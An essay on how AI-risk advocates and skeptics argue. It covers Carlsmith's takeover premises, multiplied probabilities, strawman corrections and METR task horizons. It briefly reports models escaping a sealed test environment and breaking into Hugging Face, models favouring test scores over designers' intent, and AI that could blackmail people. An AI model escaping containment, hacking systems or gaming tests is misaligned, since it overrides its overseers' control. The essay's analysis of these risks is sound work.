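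He makes a similar point about power. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. So an advocate must show that many AIs would pursue power so far that humanity would permanently lose its power if they succeeded, not just that power would be useful to an AI with almost any goal.

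Carlsmith builds some of these differences of degree into his argument. One of his premises is that AI systems will seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. A separate premise is that this will escalate to the loss of nearly all human power. He calls the difference between these two outcomes very big.

Stricter definitions keep an advocate from offering a small failure as proof of a large one. Researchers trained a simple AI agent to open chests with keys, and it learned to collect keys for their own sake. This is a real example of misalignment, but the agent is very different from an AI that would sacrifice humanity for its goal. Stricter definitions don't settle who is right, though, because Thorstad can agree with Torres that an AI with no concern for people would be extremely dangerous and still ask why anyone should expect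 developers to build one.

### A long chain of ifs

In *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (Scientific American, March 2017), Shermer illustrated his objection to long chains of events with one from Alan Winfield, a professor of electrical engineering. In Winfield's chain, we would have to build AI equivalent to a human, and it would have to understand fully how it works, improve itself until it was superintelligent, and start consuming resources, by accident or out of malice. We would then have to fail to pull the plug. Winfield concluded that the risk was improbable, though not impossible. Shermer reused the passage in 2024. Torres answered another of Shermer's articles in October 2017 and discussed evil, emotions and the speed of progress, but not the chain.

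The objection deserves an answer, because people are easily persuaded by a story in which each step sounds likely. If a disaster needs six independent steps and each has an 80% chance, the chance of all six is about 26%. At 50% each, it is about 1.6%. But a long chain doesn't by itself make the conclusion improbable. Winfield gave no numbers, and if each step had a 95% chance, the chance of disaster would be about 74%.

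The steps also aren't independent. The correct calculation takes the probability of each step on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened:

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × … × P(6, given 1 to 5)

Multiplying the separate probabilities of the six steps can give an answer that is far too low. Suppose there is an even chance that AI turns out to be both easy to push far beyond human abilities and hard to control. If it does, each step has a 90% chance of happening, and if it doesn't, each has a 10% chance. Each step considered alone then has a 50% chance, and multiplying the six gives 1.6%. But the steps tend to happen together. The chance of all six is about 53% in the first case and one in a million in the second, so the overall chance is about 27%, or 17 times the 1.6% figure. Once the first step has happened, the second has an 82% chance, and once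 both have happened, the third has an 89% chance.

Dependence between the steps can also help the skeptic, because early steps may frighten people into preventing later ones. Shermer presumably expects this when he says there will be time to build in fail-safes. Carlsmith expects a good number of "warning shots", smaller failures that come before a very damaging one, which is one reason he thinks the trillion-dollar premise could be false.

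An advocate can also reply that there is more than one route to disaster. Three independent routes with a 5% chance each give a total risk of about 14%, since the chance of avoiding all three is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. But if the three would all happen together or not at all, the total is still 5%. Retelling a takeover story with a virus instead of a computer hack adds much less than a new route would, because both versions need someone to build and lose control of the same kind of AI.

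Advocates sometimes turn the chain around and say that survival requires many things to go right. If it requires six independent things, each with an 80% chance, then our chance of surviving is 26%, and the same arithmetic now supports the advocate. Multiplication can't show which side is right, because that depends largely on whether one success anywhere is enough to save us or one failure anywhere is enough to doom us. Shermer imagines that someone pulls the plug and the danger ends, while an advocate is more likely to imagine many developers, of whom only the most careless needs to fail.

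### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith gave a probability for each step, always assuming that the previous steps had happened:

| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build the systems he describes | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
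| Some of the systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The conditions are easy to overlook. Thorstad drops them when he restates the premises, which is harmless in his paper because he doesn't multiply the probabilities. But Carlsmith says the fourth premise is much more likely if the second and third are true, so anyone who reads his 65% as the unconditional chance of a trillion-dollar disaster badly misunderstands him.

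Several critics thought the method made his answer too low. They call the problem the multiple-stage fallacy, a name Carlsmith credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise pushes the total down. They also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they treat the premises as more independent than they are. And the catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false. For example, there might be no strong incentive to build a dangerous system, but someone could build one out of scientific curiosity.

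Carlsmith accepts the last point and says his estimate is a lower bound, though he would add only a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit the premises. On the other two, he answers that an argument with few premises can make it hard to see how many things have to happen. As a check, he cut the argument to three premises and still got about 5%. He also rewrote it as an argument that we will be fine, and got about 95%. He admits this is a weak test, since he had grown used to the six original premises and made his numbers consistent across the versions.

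Soares's comments provide a better test. He used the three-premise version and got 77%. These are the two sets of numbers:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build the systems | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% |
| The dangerous ones disempower humanity, and this is an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
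| All three | about 5% | 77% |

Both men used three premises, so the number of steps can't explain the gap between their estimates. The table also shows that they should discuss the second and third premises rather than the first. Adopting Soares's number for the first premise alone would raise Carlsmith's total only to about 6%, while adopting his numbers for the other two would raise it to about 59%. An advocate in Soares's position could therefore convince Carlsmith that AI is advancing quickly and hardly change his estimate.

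Soares didn't quite use Carlsmith's definition. He said he would use his own concept of "AI systems worth worrying about". So even though Carlsmith had defined his systems carefully, some of the disagreement may still be about what the first premise means.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates makes almost the opposite complaint, that a single average can make the danger look too high. He focuses on cases where the probability of each step is uncertain by a factor of ten or more. His best estimate of the risk is about 1.6%, but he thinks the average is misleading and prefers to say that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

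A variation on the earlier example shows how an average can mislead. Suppose again that each of six steps has either a 90% or a 10% chance of happening, but that a separate coin toss decides which for each step. The average chance of disaster is 1.6%. But in 57 of the 64 possible combinations the chance is below 0.7%, and more than half of the average comes from the one combination in which every step has a 90% chance. Someone in this position is probably quite safe, but because they don't know which combination they are in, they have a good reason to find out, and perhaps to insure against the worst one.

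### Can anyone rely on these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't rely at all on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They say a forecaster has three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it. The first is to use past cases, as car insurers do, but human extinction by AI has no similar past cases. The second is to use a theory that people trust. This works fairly well for asteroids, because scientists have seen thousands of small impacts and can calculate how often large ones should happen, but nobody has such a theory of how AI will develop or how people will govern it. That leaves personal judgment, and in the tournament they examined, the estimates ranged from about 12% down to nearly zero. They add that framing the questions differently might have changed the numbers.

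A good track record doesn't solve the problem either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfect forecaster and a rival who is just as good except that he never gives an event less than a 1% chance. He would call a one-in-a-million disaster 10,000 times more likely than it is. But very few events are that unlikely, and each one hurts his score only slightly. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show which of the two was better, and under another about a trillion.

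This is a strong argument against trusting anyone who says 1% when the truth might be one in a million, but it is weaker against larger errors. By the same formula, it would take roughly ten thousand forecasts to detect a forecaster who never went below 10%. That is still a lot, and skill at predicting elections may not carry over to predicting extinction.

Carlsmith agrees that people should hold his numbers "very lightly". He gives them anyway because he thinks they communicate his views better than a phrase like "significant risk" and make disagreement more productive. His exchange with Soares supports him, and so does one of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples. Lina Khan, who then chaired the Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, which bewildered experts. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as evidence that people interpret the same number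 in wildly different ways. But if Khan had said only that she was an optimist who saw some risk, nobody would have noticed the difference in interpretation.

A reader of their essay also pointed out that people who give a p(doom) rarely say what they assume will be done about the danger. Scientists can estimate the chance that an asteroid hits the Earth if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies already try to make their systems controllable so they can sell them. If two people both say 10%, one who means the risk if nobody makes any special effort is much less worried than one who means the risk that remains after everyone has tried their best.

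Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would help even if existential risk were negligible. They also say restrictions would probably increase that risk. In a comment on their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. He was happy with policies that help if the risk is low, but thought they should also help if it is high.

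Englander is right that estimates too unreliable to justify a ban are also too unreliable to show that a ban would make things worse. But AI as Normal Technology makes a good case that no government should base a costly law mainly on someone's p(doom). Carlsmith reports that low and high guesses for his own premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. An advocate who quotes his 5% to a legislator should also mention how much his estimates vary.

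## Correcting strawmen on both sides

An advocate who has stated their claim precisely can check whether an objection applies to it. Often it doesn't, because the skeptic has attacked a strawman, a weaker claim than the one advocates hold. To correct this fairly, the advocate quotes the claim the skeptic attacked, states the claim advocates hold, explains the difference, and says how much of the objection still applies. The last step is the easiest to skip, but without it the advocate may have shown only that the skeptic worded the claim wrongly.

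The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) took all four steps with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who had criticized *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential book on AI risk. In *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, MIRI replied that Bostrom never called it "easy" to build a generally intelligent machine, and never said that intelligence could be infinite or make a machine omnipotent. His argument needs only an AI with the kind of advantage over people that people have over chimpanzees. MIRI then called Davis's article one of the more substantive critiques of its views and answered his deeper points.

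### The common misreadings

Most of the misreadings that advocates correct appear in the Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*. The institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, blames journalists for several of them. Articles about Stephen Hawking's warnings tend to carry a picture of an armed robot and suggest that machines will become conscious, turn evil and rise up. The institute says this is exactly the scenario AI researchers don't worry about. Popular Science complained in *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* that news sites had put alarming headlines on a "remarkably even-handed" letter from the institute.

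| Misreading | Correction | What a skeptic can still doubt |
|---|---|---|
| AI would have to be conscious | What it does matters, not what it feels | That it would have goals nobody gave it |
| AI would have to be evil | It could harm people while pursuing some other goal | That anyone would build an AI so indifferent to people |
| AI would need a robot body | It could act over the internet and through people it pays or deceives | That it could manage without human workers |
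| AI would "wake up" | It could become dangerous as its abilities grow, with no moment of awakening | That its abilities will grow that far |

On consciousness, the institute points out that being hit by a driverless car is just as bad whether or not the car feels anything. Russell makes the same point in *Human Compatible*, where he argues that if you worked out from a program's code that it would destroy humanity, learning that it would also be conscious wouldn't change your prediction.

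This is a good answer to someone who thinks only a conscious machine could do harm, but some skeptics mean that only a conscious being can want anything. The institute replies that a heat-seeking missile has a goal in the only sense that matters to the person it is chasing. But engineers gave the missile that goal, and it never develops another. A skeptic who accepts the example can still ask where an AI's unwanted goals would come from, and the advocate needs the argument from instrumental convergence to answer.

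The institute answers the second misreading with a comparison: people don't hate ants, but they will flood an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam. This illustrates how indifference can kill. But ants are still plentiful after all the dams people have built, so an advocate who warns of extinction has to explain why an AI would go so much further.

The third correction has become easier to make. Riemer and Peter, writing for the University of Sydney, reject Sam Altman's July 2026 announcement that we are now in "the singularity", but they also report that two of OpenAI's models escaped a sealed test environment, reached the internet and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, all without needing a body. Still, breaking into a company's servers falls far short of running power stations and chip factories, which an AI would have to do if it had got rid of people.

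Some of the institute's "myths" are open disputes. One is that machines can't control humans. The institute replies that we control tigers by being smarter than they are, but a skeptic can understand that argument and still reject it. Skeptics have their own lists of myths. ITIF (2016), a technology think tank, warned that myths about AI were spreading faster than the technology was advancing and could hold back economic growth.

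Many critics don't need these corrections. Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* is scathing about "doomers", but it correctly explains that they expect AI to kill us for our atoms, not out of hatred. In a recent academic article, Bareis and Ackerl describe the feared systems as "power-seeking" and mention neither malice nor robots when they introduce the idea. If an advocate tells critics like these that AI needn't be evil, they will only conclude that advocates don't listen.

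Many people dismiss existential risk altogether because they find it implausible that a superintelligence would go rogue. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, considers this a mistake. He thinks the main danger is that superintelligence would give people so much power that they could easily create dangerous technologies. That is a fair reply to someone who thinks nothing could go wrong. But Carlsmith's claim is about AI that takes power for its own ends, so an advocate who switches from that claim to Nielsen's has changed the subject. They should say so, and admit that the skeptic may have been right about the first claim.

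### "Ludicrous"

Yampolskiy's 2021 survey lists one sentence under "Strawman objections", which dismisses as "ludicrous" the thought that "these systems would wake up and take over the world". The survey doesn't explain what is wrong with the sentence. Out of context, it looks like a clear strawman, because advocates worry about future systems far more capable than present ones and don't expect anything to wake up.

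The sentence comes from Julian Togelius, a New York University professor who develops AI for video games, in a 2020 blog post called *How many AGIs can dance on the head of a pin?* He used "these systems" to mean the AI of the time, and had just given examples of software that generated fake fingerprints, played strategy games or wrote erotic fan fiction. He says in the next sentence that the superintelligence debate isn't about any AI that exists. He had already noticed the difference an advocate would point out, so Yampolskiy has made a strawman of him.

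An advocate can fairly object to "wake up", but the rest of Togelius's post doesn't depend on it. Togelius had also read the literature. He recommends Bostrom's book and says it contains good arguments, so it is hard to attribute his doubts to ignorance.

One of his doubts is about the word "intelligence", whose definitions he says are either precise or relevant, but not both. For example, one well-known mathematical definition can't be computed, and humans would score rather low on it. Without a definition that works, he can't see what it means for a machine to keep becoming more intelligent.

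The other is about what it takes to make AI. In 2020 a popular machine learning library had 2.5 million lines of code, and the core of the Linux operating system had 28 million, written by about 14,000 developers. The hardware depends on hundreds of suppliers, specialized machines and rare minerals. Togelius concludes that if intelligence is whatever is needed to make AI, it belongs to civilization as a whole, and an AI that improved only its own algorithms would soon reach a limit.

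His first doubt barely affects Carlsmith's argument, which hardly uses the word "intelligence", but it is a serious problem for anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion. The second applies to any story in which an AI improves itself in isolation. An advocate could reply that the AI might use the existing supply chain, as companies do, but that would take longer and involve many people who might notice.

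Some of his other arguments depend on what AI could do when he made them. In 2023 he compared the danger from AI to that from the video game *Elden Ring* because, according to BGR's *AI Researcher Says AI Threat To Humanity's Existence Is 'Ridiculous'*, no AI of the time could modify itself or spread over the internet. Anyone who uses that argument has to keep checking that AI still can't do these things.

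The doubt about definitions has held up better. Togelius (2023), in *AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms*, finds predictions of AI doom woefully vague compared with nuclear war or pandemics. In another post that summer, he complained that people treat intelligence like mass, which has no upper limit, when it may be more like funniness. We can rank jokes, but it is hard to imagine one ten times funnier than the funniest we have heard. Togelius (2025) argues that we have already reached AGI several times in history if we define it in economic terms. Pointing out that AI needn't become conscious to be dangerous would not answer any of these objections.

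### Two replies to one talk

In October 2016 the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave a skeptical talk in Zagreb, which he published on his website, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence* (2016). He first sets out Bostrom's argument properly, in six premises, and then presents a deliberate strawman of it. A robot built to tell jokes spends a weekend improving itself, and by Monday it is so funny that the human species dies laughing. Cegłowski admits that this is a caricature and says he wants to "vaccinate" his audience.

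MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) paraphrases 22 of Cegłowski's arguments and answers them one by one. Eleven are about whether the danger is real, and 11 are about what believing in it does to people. The response then praises his summary of Bostrom but corrects one detail: Bostrom says that self-improvement would help with many goals, not that every AI will want to improve itself.

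Several of the arguments have silly names but make serious points. In the "Argument From Emus", Cegłowski recalls that Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to massacre emus in the 1930s and lost, so superior intelligence and technology don't guarantee victory. MIRI replies that the cleverer side learns from repeated encounters, as people did when they moved from clubbing rats to poisoning them. Cegłowski also imagines Stephen Hawking failing to get his cat into a carrier, however well he understands cats, and suggests that an AI on a server might have the same trouble getting us to do what it wants. MIRI answers that people are easier to influence than cats, because an AI could persuade, hire or blackmail them.

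MIRI also concedes some points to Cegłowski. His "Argument From Slavic Pessimism" is that we can't even build a secure webcam, so we won't get an AI's values right on the first try. MIRI calls this a good reason not to try, and recommends giving advanced AI limited tasks and designing it to tolerate mistakes. It also agrees that the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI is "a huge problem".

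Even this careful reply misses part of one argument. Cegłowski says that if you stranded Intel's best chip designers on a desert island, it would be centuries before they could start making microchips. MIRI's paraphrase keeps his general point, that a civilization's power comes from combining many people's intelligence and experience, but drops the chip designers. MIRI replies that a server farm could hold whole villages of Einsteins, all drawing on everything humanity knows. But like the stranded designers, those Einsteins would have no factory. This objection is close to Togelius's point about supply chains, and MIRI doesn't answer it.

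MIRI ends its response to Cegłowski by listing five of its beliefs and saying it would be much more sympathetic to him if it gave up any of them. The list gives skeptics specific claims to dispute. One is that an agent can become more powerful without becoming more benevolent. Another is that AI could improve itself in a feedback loop with a doubling time closer to weeks than to years.

Yampolskiy, by contrast, dismisses eight of Cegłowski's arguments by name alone, without acknowledging that he agrees with one of them, the argument from Slavic pessimism. He says in his introduction that we can learn a lot about how safe future AI will be from the "abysmal safety and security of modern software", and he mentions how insecure internet-connected devices are. Cegłowski makes the same point, using a webcam as his example.

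### Strawmen of skeptics

Yampolskiy also collects more than thirty insults that skeptics have used, from "luddite" to "mental masturbation", and many of them really are insulting. Skeptics can be very unfair. *The Cult of Gai* (Togelius, 2022) portrays advocates as a doomsday cult whose leader is more than 99% sure of extinction and whose members ignore all arguments. That doesn't describe Carlsmith, whose first estimate was about 5% and who published his critics' objections.

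But some of the insults turn out not to be insults when one checks the sources. Yampolskiy says that skeptics call AI safety experts "alchemists", but Cegłowski compares everyone's understanding of the mind to alchemy, including his own, and praises the alchemists as diligent experimenters who got a lot right. Yampolskiy also takes the word "nonsense" from Togelius, who uses it to describe medieval debates about angels, although Togelius does say that the superintelligence debate reminds him of them.

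The list also reduces a real criticism to the phrase "parlor tricks." Cegłowski was complaining about people who multiply astronomical numbers of future lives by tiny probabilities to justify strange conclusions. Yampolskiy does much the same a few pages later, when he says that even the tiniest probability of superintelligence, multiplied by the infinite value of the universe, counts against skepticism.

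Yampolskiy then quotes five of what Russell calls "instantly regrettable remarks" by AI researchers. One is that horses have superhuman strength and nobody worries about proving that horses are safe. Another is that we don't worry about black holes materializing near the Earth, so we shouldn't worry about superintelligence. Yampolskiy leaves out Russell's refutations as unnecessary, but without them the remarks just make AI researchers look foolish. Russell's answer to the second remark is short and useful. He says that if a large fraction of the world's physicists were trying to make such black holes, we would ask them whether it was safe.

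This is a strange way to write a paper meant to reduce skepticism among AI researchers, and it put off at least one reader who was not hostile to the subject. After someone on a forum popular with advocates recommended the survey as a list of citations, this reader replied that some of its rebuttals seemed poorly thought through. The reader also complained that Yampolskiy wrote as if no coherent objection existed, when an honest reasoner would admit that some facts fit the other side better. If the citations were as biased as the rhetoric, the reader added, the survey wouldn't be useful even as a list. One comment can't show how common this reaction is, but it shows how an unfair summary can make people distrust the parts they haven't checked.

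The Future of Life Institute warns its own side against judging Andrew Ng by his quip that worrying about superintelligence is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. It says Ng does care about AI safety but gives priority to nearer-term problems because he expects superintelligence to take longer.

### Answering the strongest version

Steelmanning, the opposite of attacking a strawman, means working out the strongest version of an opponent's view and answering that. For example, MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) notes that Chollet, an AI researcher, had attacked only self-improvement, which is one of several reasons to expect AI to advance quickly. But it also says that his questions matter for rapid progress of any kind, and answers them on that basis.

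The remark about horses also has a stronger version, which is that being superhuman at one thing doesn't give an animal or a machine power over people. An advocate therefore has to say which abilities would. Soares and Carlsmith discussed that question.

An advocate who tries to improve a skeptic's objection risks answering a view the skeptic doesn't hold. Suppose an advocate turns Togelius's objection into a forecast that chip shortages will slow AI down, and replies with figures on new factories. Togelius actually doubts that "general intelligence" is something a human or a machine can have at all, so more factories wouldn't change his mind. Advocates are especially likely to make this mistake when they already know how to answer the new version.

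The remedy is to ask the skeptic, "Is this what you mean?" If the answer is no, the advocate should go back to the original words, even if the improved version was more interesting. When the skeptic isn't there to ask, the advocate can quote the original next to the improved version so that readers can see what changed.

### Does repeating a myth strengthen it?

Correcting a misreading starts with repeating it, which psychologists used to warn against. In an unpublished study from the 2000s, Ian Skurnik and colleagues gave people a flyer of myths and facts about the flu vaccine. Half an hour later, readers remembered some of the myths as facts. The explanation was that repetition makes a claim familiar, and people tend to believe what is familiar.

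Later experiments mostly failed to find this "backfire effect". Ecker, Hogan and Lewandowsky (2017), in *Reminders and Repetition of Misinformation*, found that corrections worked better when they repeated the false claim. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020) then tested the situation where backfire seemed most likely, when people first hear a false claim from its correction. Across three experiments with 1,718 participants, people who saw only the correction were no more misinformed a week later than people who had seen neither the claim nor the correction.

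Corrections are also said to backfire because people defend their politics. Nyhan and Reifler (2010), in *When Corrections Fail*, reported that conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it had them. Wood and Porter (2019) tested more than 10,000 participants on 52 political issues and concluded that none of the corrections had caused this reaction. Nyhan wrote in 2021 that others had exaggerated his finding and that corrections usually make people's beliefs at least somewhat more accurate. He said the bigger problem is that the improvement often wears off.

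These experiments mostly concerned factual claims that researchers could check, not arguments about future AI. They give advocates no reason to avoid saying "No, it doesn't have to be conscious", though advocates may have to repeat it.

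## Answering "it is too far off to worry about"

Some skeptics accept that superintelligence could be dangerous but think it is so far away that working on the danger now is a waste of effort. An advocate can answer that superintelligence may arrive soon, or that making it safe may take longer than the time we have, even if we have decades. The first answer needs evidence about how fast AI is improving, and the second needs evidence about how long the safety work will take and how much of it people can do in advance.

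### Reasons to wait

The best-known version of this doubt comes from Andrew Ng, who was chief scientist at the Chinese web company Baidu in 2015. In an interview that appears in Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might colonize Mars in a few hundred years and overcrowd it, but he thought nobody could do anything useful about that today. He said evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and he didn't know how to "productively work on that". He didn't mind if others tried, and Fortune (2016) reported that he had no objection to committees on the subject as long as he didn't have to sit on one.

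Ng also gave a technical reason in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*. He said almost all the value of deep learning came from systems that learned from examples people had labeled, and the supply of those examples was limited. Researchers hoped for a breakthrough in other kinds of learning, but none could predict when it would come. Ng saw no "realistic path" from there to a threat to humanity, and he thought fear of killer AI was already leading policymakers to spend resources on an imaginary problem.

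That obstacle didn't last long. Today's language models learn most of what they know from unlabeled text. A skeptic can still say that some other piece is missing, and many researchers would agree, since only 27% of Field's respondents thought existing methods could produce AGI. Yampolskiy allows that this may be true, but says we need all the time we can get to develop safety mechanisms. This is the second answer, and it leaves open whether AGI is near.

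Skeptics also point to past predictions that failed. According to the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), AI scientists' record of predicting progress is "mixed at best", because they are experts at building systems, not at long-term forecasting. But poor forecasters can be wrong in either direction. Both the specialists and the superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament had underestimated progress by mid-2025. A poor record is a reason to spread one's guesses over a wider range of dates, including early ones.

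In 2016 Oren Etzioni asked AI experts when they expected superintelligence, and many chose "more than 25 years", an answer that covers 2042 as well as the year 3000. He concluded that superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that his headline could just as well have been that 75 percent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

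The computer scientist Michael Littman gave a different reason for waiting. He told an interviewer in 2015 that proposing specific safety mechanisms for AGI was like "trying to engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars". Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that safety researchers, including Yampolskiy, have published a great deal. That shows people can write papers about AGI safety, but not that the work will be useful, which is what Littman doubted.

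Advocates later gained a better reply, because researchers can now study capable systems that misbehave. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) mentions that leading models have tended to put scoring well on tests ahead of what their designers want. Littman's objection is weaker than it was in 2015, though he could still ask whether a remedy that works on these models would work on a superintelligence.

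### Russell's reply to the Mars analogy

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell makes two objections to Ng's comparison. First, when to start work depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start. Second, nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies and governments already put huge resources into making AI more capable. Russell thinks a fairer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there.

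The second objection is stronger. The asteroid analogy is less helpful here, because astronomers would know when the asteroid was coming and roughly what to do about it. In another of Russell's analogies, retold by Time, aliens email humanity to say they will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and get an out-of-office reply. This analogy also assumes that something is definitely coming. Ng doubted that, and said he wouldn't know what to do about it anyway.

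### How much does waiting cost?

Russell's point about lead time is easier to assess with numbers. Suppose a skeptic gives dangerous AI a 5% chance of arriving within 10 years, 15% within 20, 30% within 30 and 45% within 40. An advocate expects it much sooner and gives 50%, 70%, 80% and 85%. These figures are invented, and so are the lengths of time that safety might take. If the work takes L years and starts s years from now, it will be late if AI arrives first:

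P(late) = P(AI arrives within s + L years)

| Time needed for safety | Skeptic, start now | Skeptic, start in 10 years | Advocate, start now | Advocate, start in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 15% | 50% | 70% |
| 20 years | 15% | 30% | 70% | 80% |
| 30 years | 30% | 45% | 80% | 85% |

If the three lengths are equally likely, waiting raises the chance of being late from 17% to 30% on the skeptic's dates, and from 67% to 78% on the advocate's. The increase is slightly larger on the skeptic's dates because waiting matters only if AI arrives in the ten years after the work would otherwise have finished, and the advocate thinks AI will probably arrive before then. An advocate can therefore use the lead-time argument without persuading anyone that AI is near.

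But the argument works only if there is some chance, even a small one, that AI will arrive fairly early. It fails against someone who is certain that AI is at least 200 years away and thinks safety will take 30, because that person loses nothing by waiting until 2100. The advocate could challenge that certainty by citing Ng's own remark that nobody could predict the next breakthrough. This is easier than arguing that safety might take 200 years too, which nobody has shown.

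The table also assumes that a year of work now achieves as much as a year of work later. Littman would say it achieves much less. If the next ten years of work achieve only as much as two years of later work, when people know what the systems look like, a 20-year job that starts now will take 28 years. On the skeptic's dates, it has about a 27% chance of being late, only slightly below the 30% chance if everyone waits.

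Being late doesn't necessarily lead to disaster, either. For someone who thinks unsafe AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the 13 percentage points that the skeptic loses by waiting add 0.13 percentage points of risk. They would compare that with what the same money could do elsewhere.

In the columns that use the advocate's own dates, starting safety work today still leaves a 67% chance of being late. More safety research alone won't be enough, so someone who believes those dates should also want AI to arrive later. If safety takes 20 years, delaying AI by ten would cut the chance of being late from 70% to 50%. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on OpenAI's board, now predicts very rapid progress and wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape.

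### METR's task horizons

Advocates who say AI may come soon usually show a chart from METR. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer as saying that many people first encountered the argument that AI will matter a great deal through the chart.

METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which that chance is 50%.

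In January, METR (2026) estimated the task-completion time horizon of GPT-4, released in 2023, at under four minutes, and that of Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, at 320 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. METR had just increased the number of test tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By May, a little over three months later, models had improved so much that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

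On 20 November, METR published a post titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks they can finish is reported to double roughly every 3.6 months, a rate that amounts to about tenfold growth in a year.

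This is good evidence of rapid progress, but METR warns that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do whatever a person can do in two hours. The people METR times are new to the task, so an employee who knows the project might be much faster. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, and a computer can score them. When METR judged the models' work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically, the models did substantially worse.

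The estimates also depend on which tasks METR includes. In January its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, mainly because the tasks had changed. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.5 was 170 to 729 minutes.

It is unclear whether progress on tasks that computers can score extends to work that needs judgment. The research institute Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, but these were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where it is easy for computers to check answers and for developers to train models. Epoch AI warned that other skills may not have sped up similarly. METR's November tests support this caution. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design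 new tests for AI, and its staff found none of those tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Results inside the companies

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart suggests. He uses data released by OpenAI and Google on how well AI does their own researchers' tasks. AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he adjusted OpenAI's figure upward to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Extrapolations from METR's chart give task lengths 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

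Part of the gap exists because the two measures count different things. An expert might do one of METR's tasks up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers METR used. If that explains a factor of ten, the remaining gap is three- or fourfold. Even the full 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, which would take 18 months at METR's current rate.

Naam's stronger claim is that the gap is growing. OpenAI's horizon on real tasks rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, we won't be able to use the chart to predict when AI will take over AI research. But four months is a short period, and researchers choose which tasks to hand over. They may have given AI harder ones as it improved, which would make its progress look slower than it was.

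By contrast, METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and concluded that in October it was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thinks the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times, and that about 80% of the acceleration comes from using AI in research. Even some safety researchers had expected a smaller speedup. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

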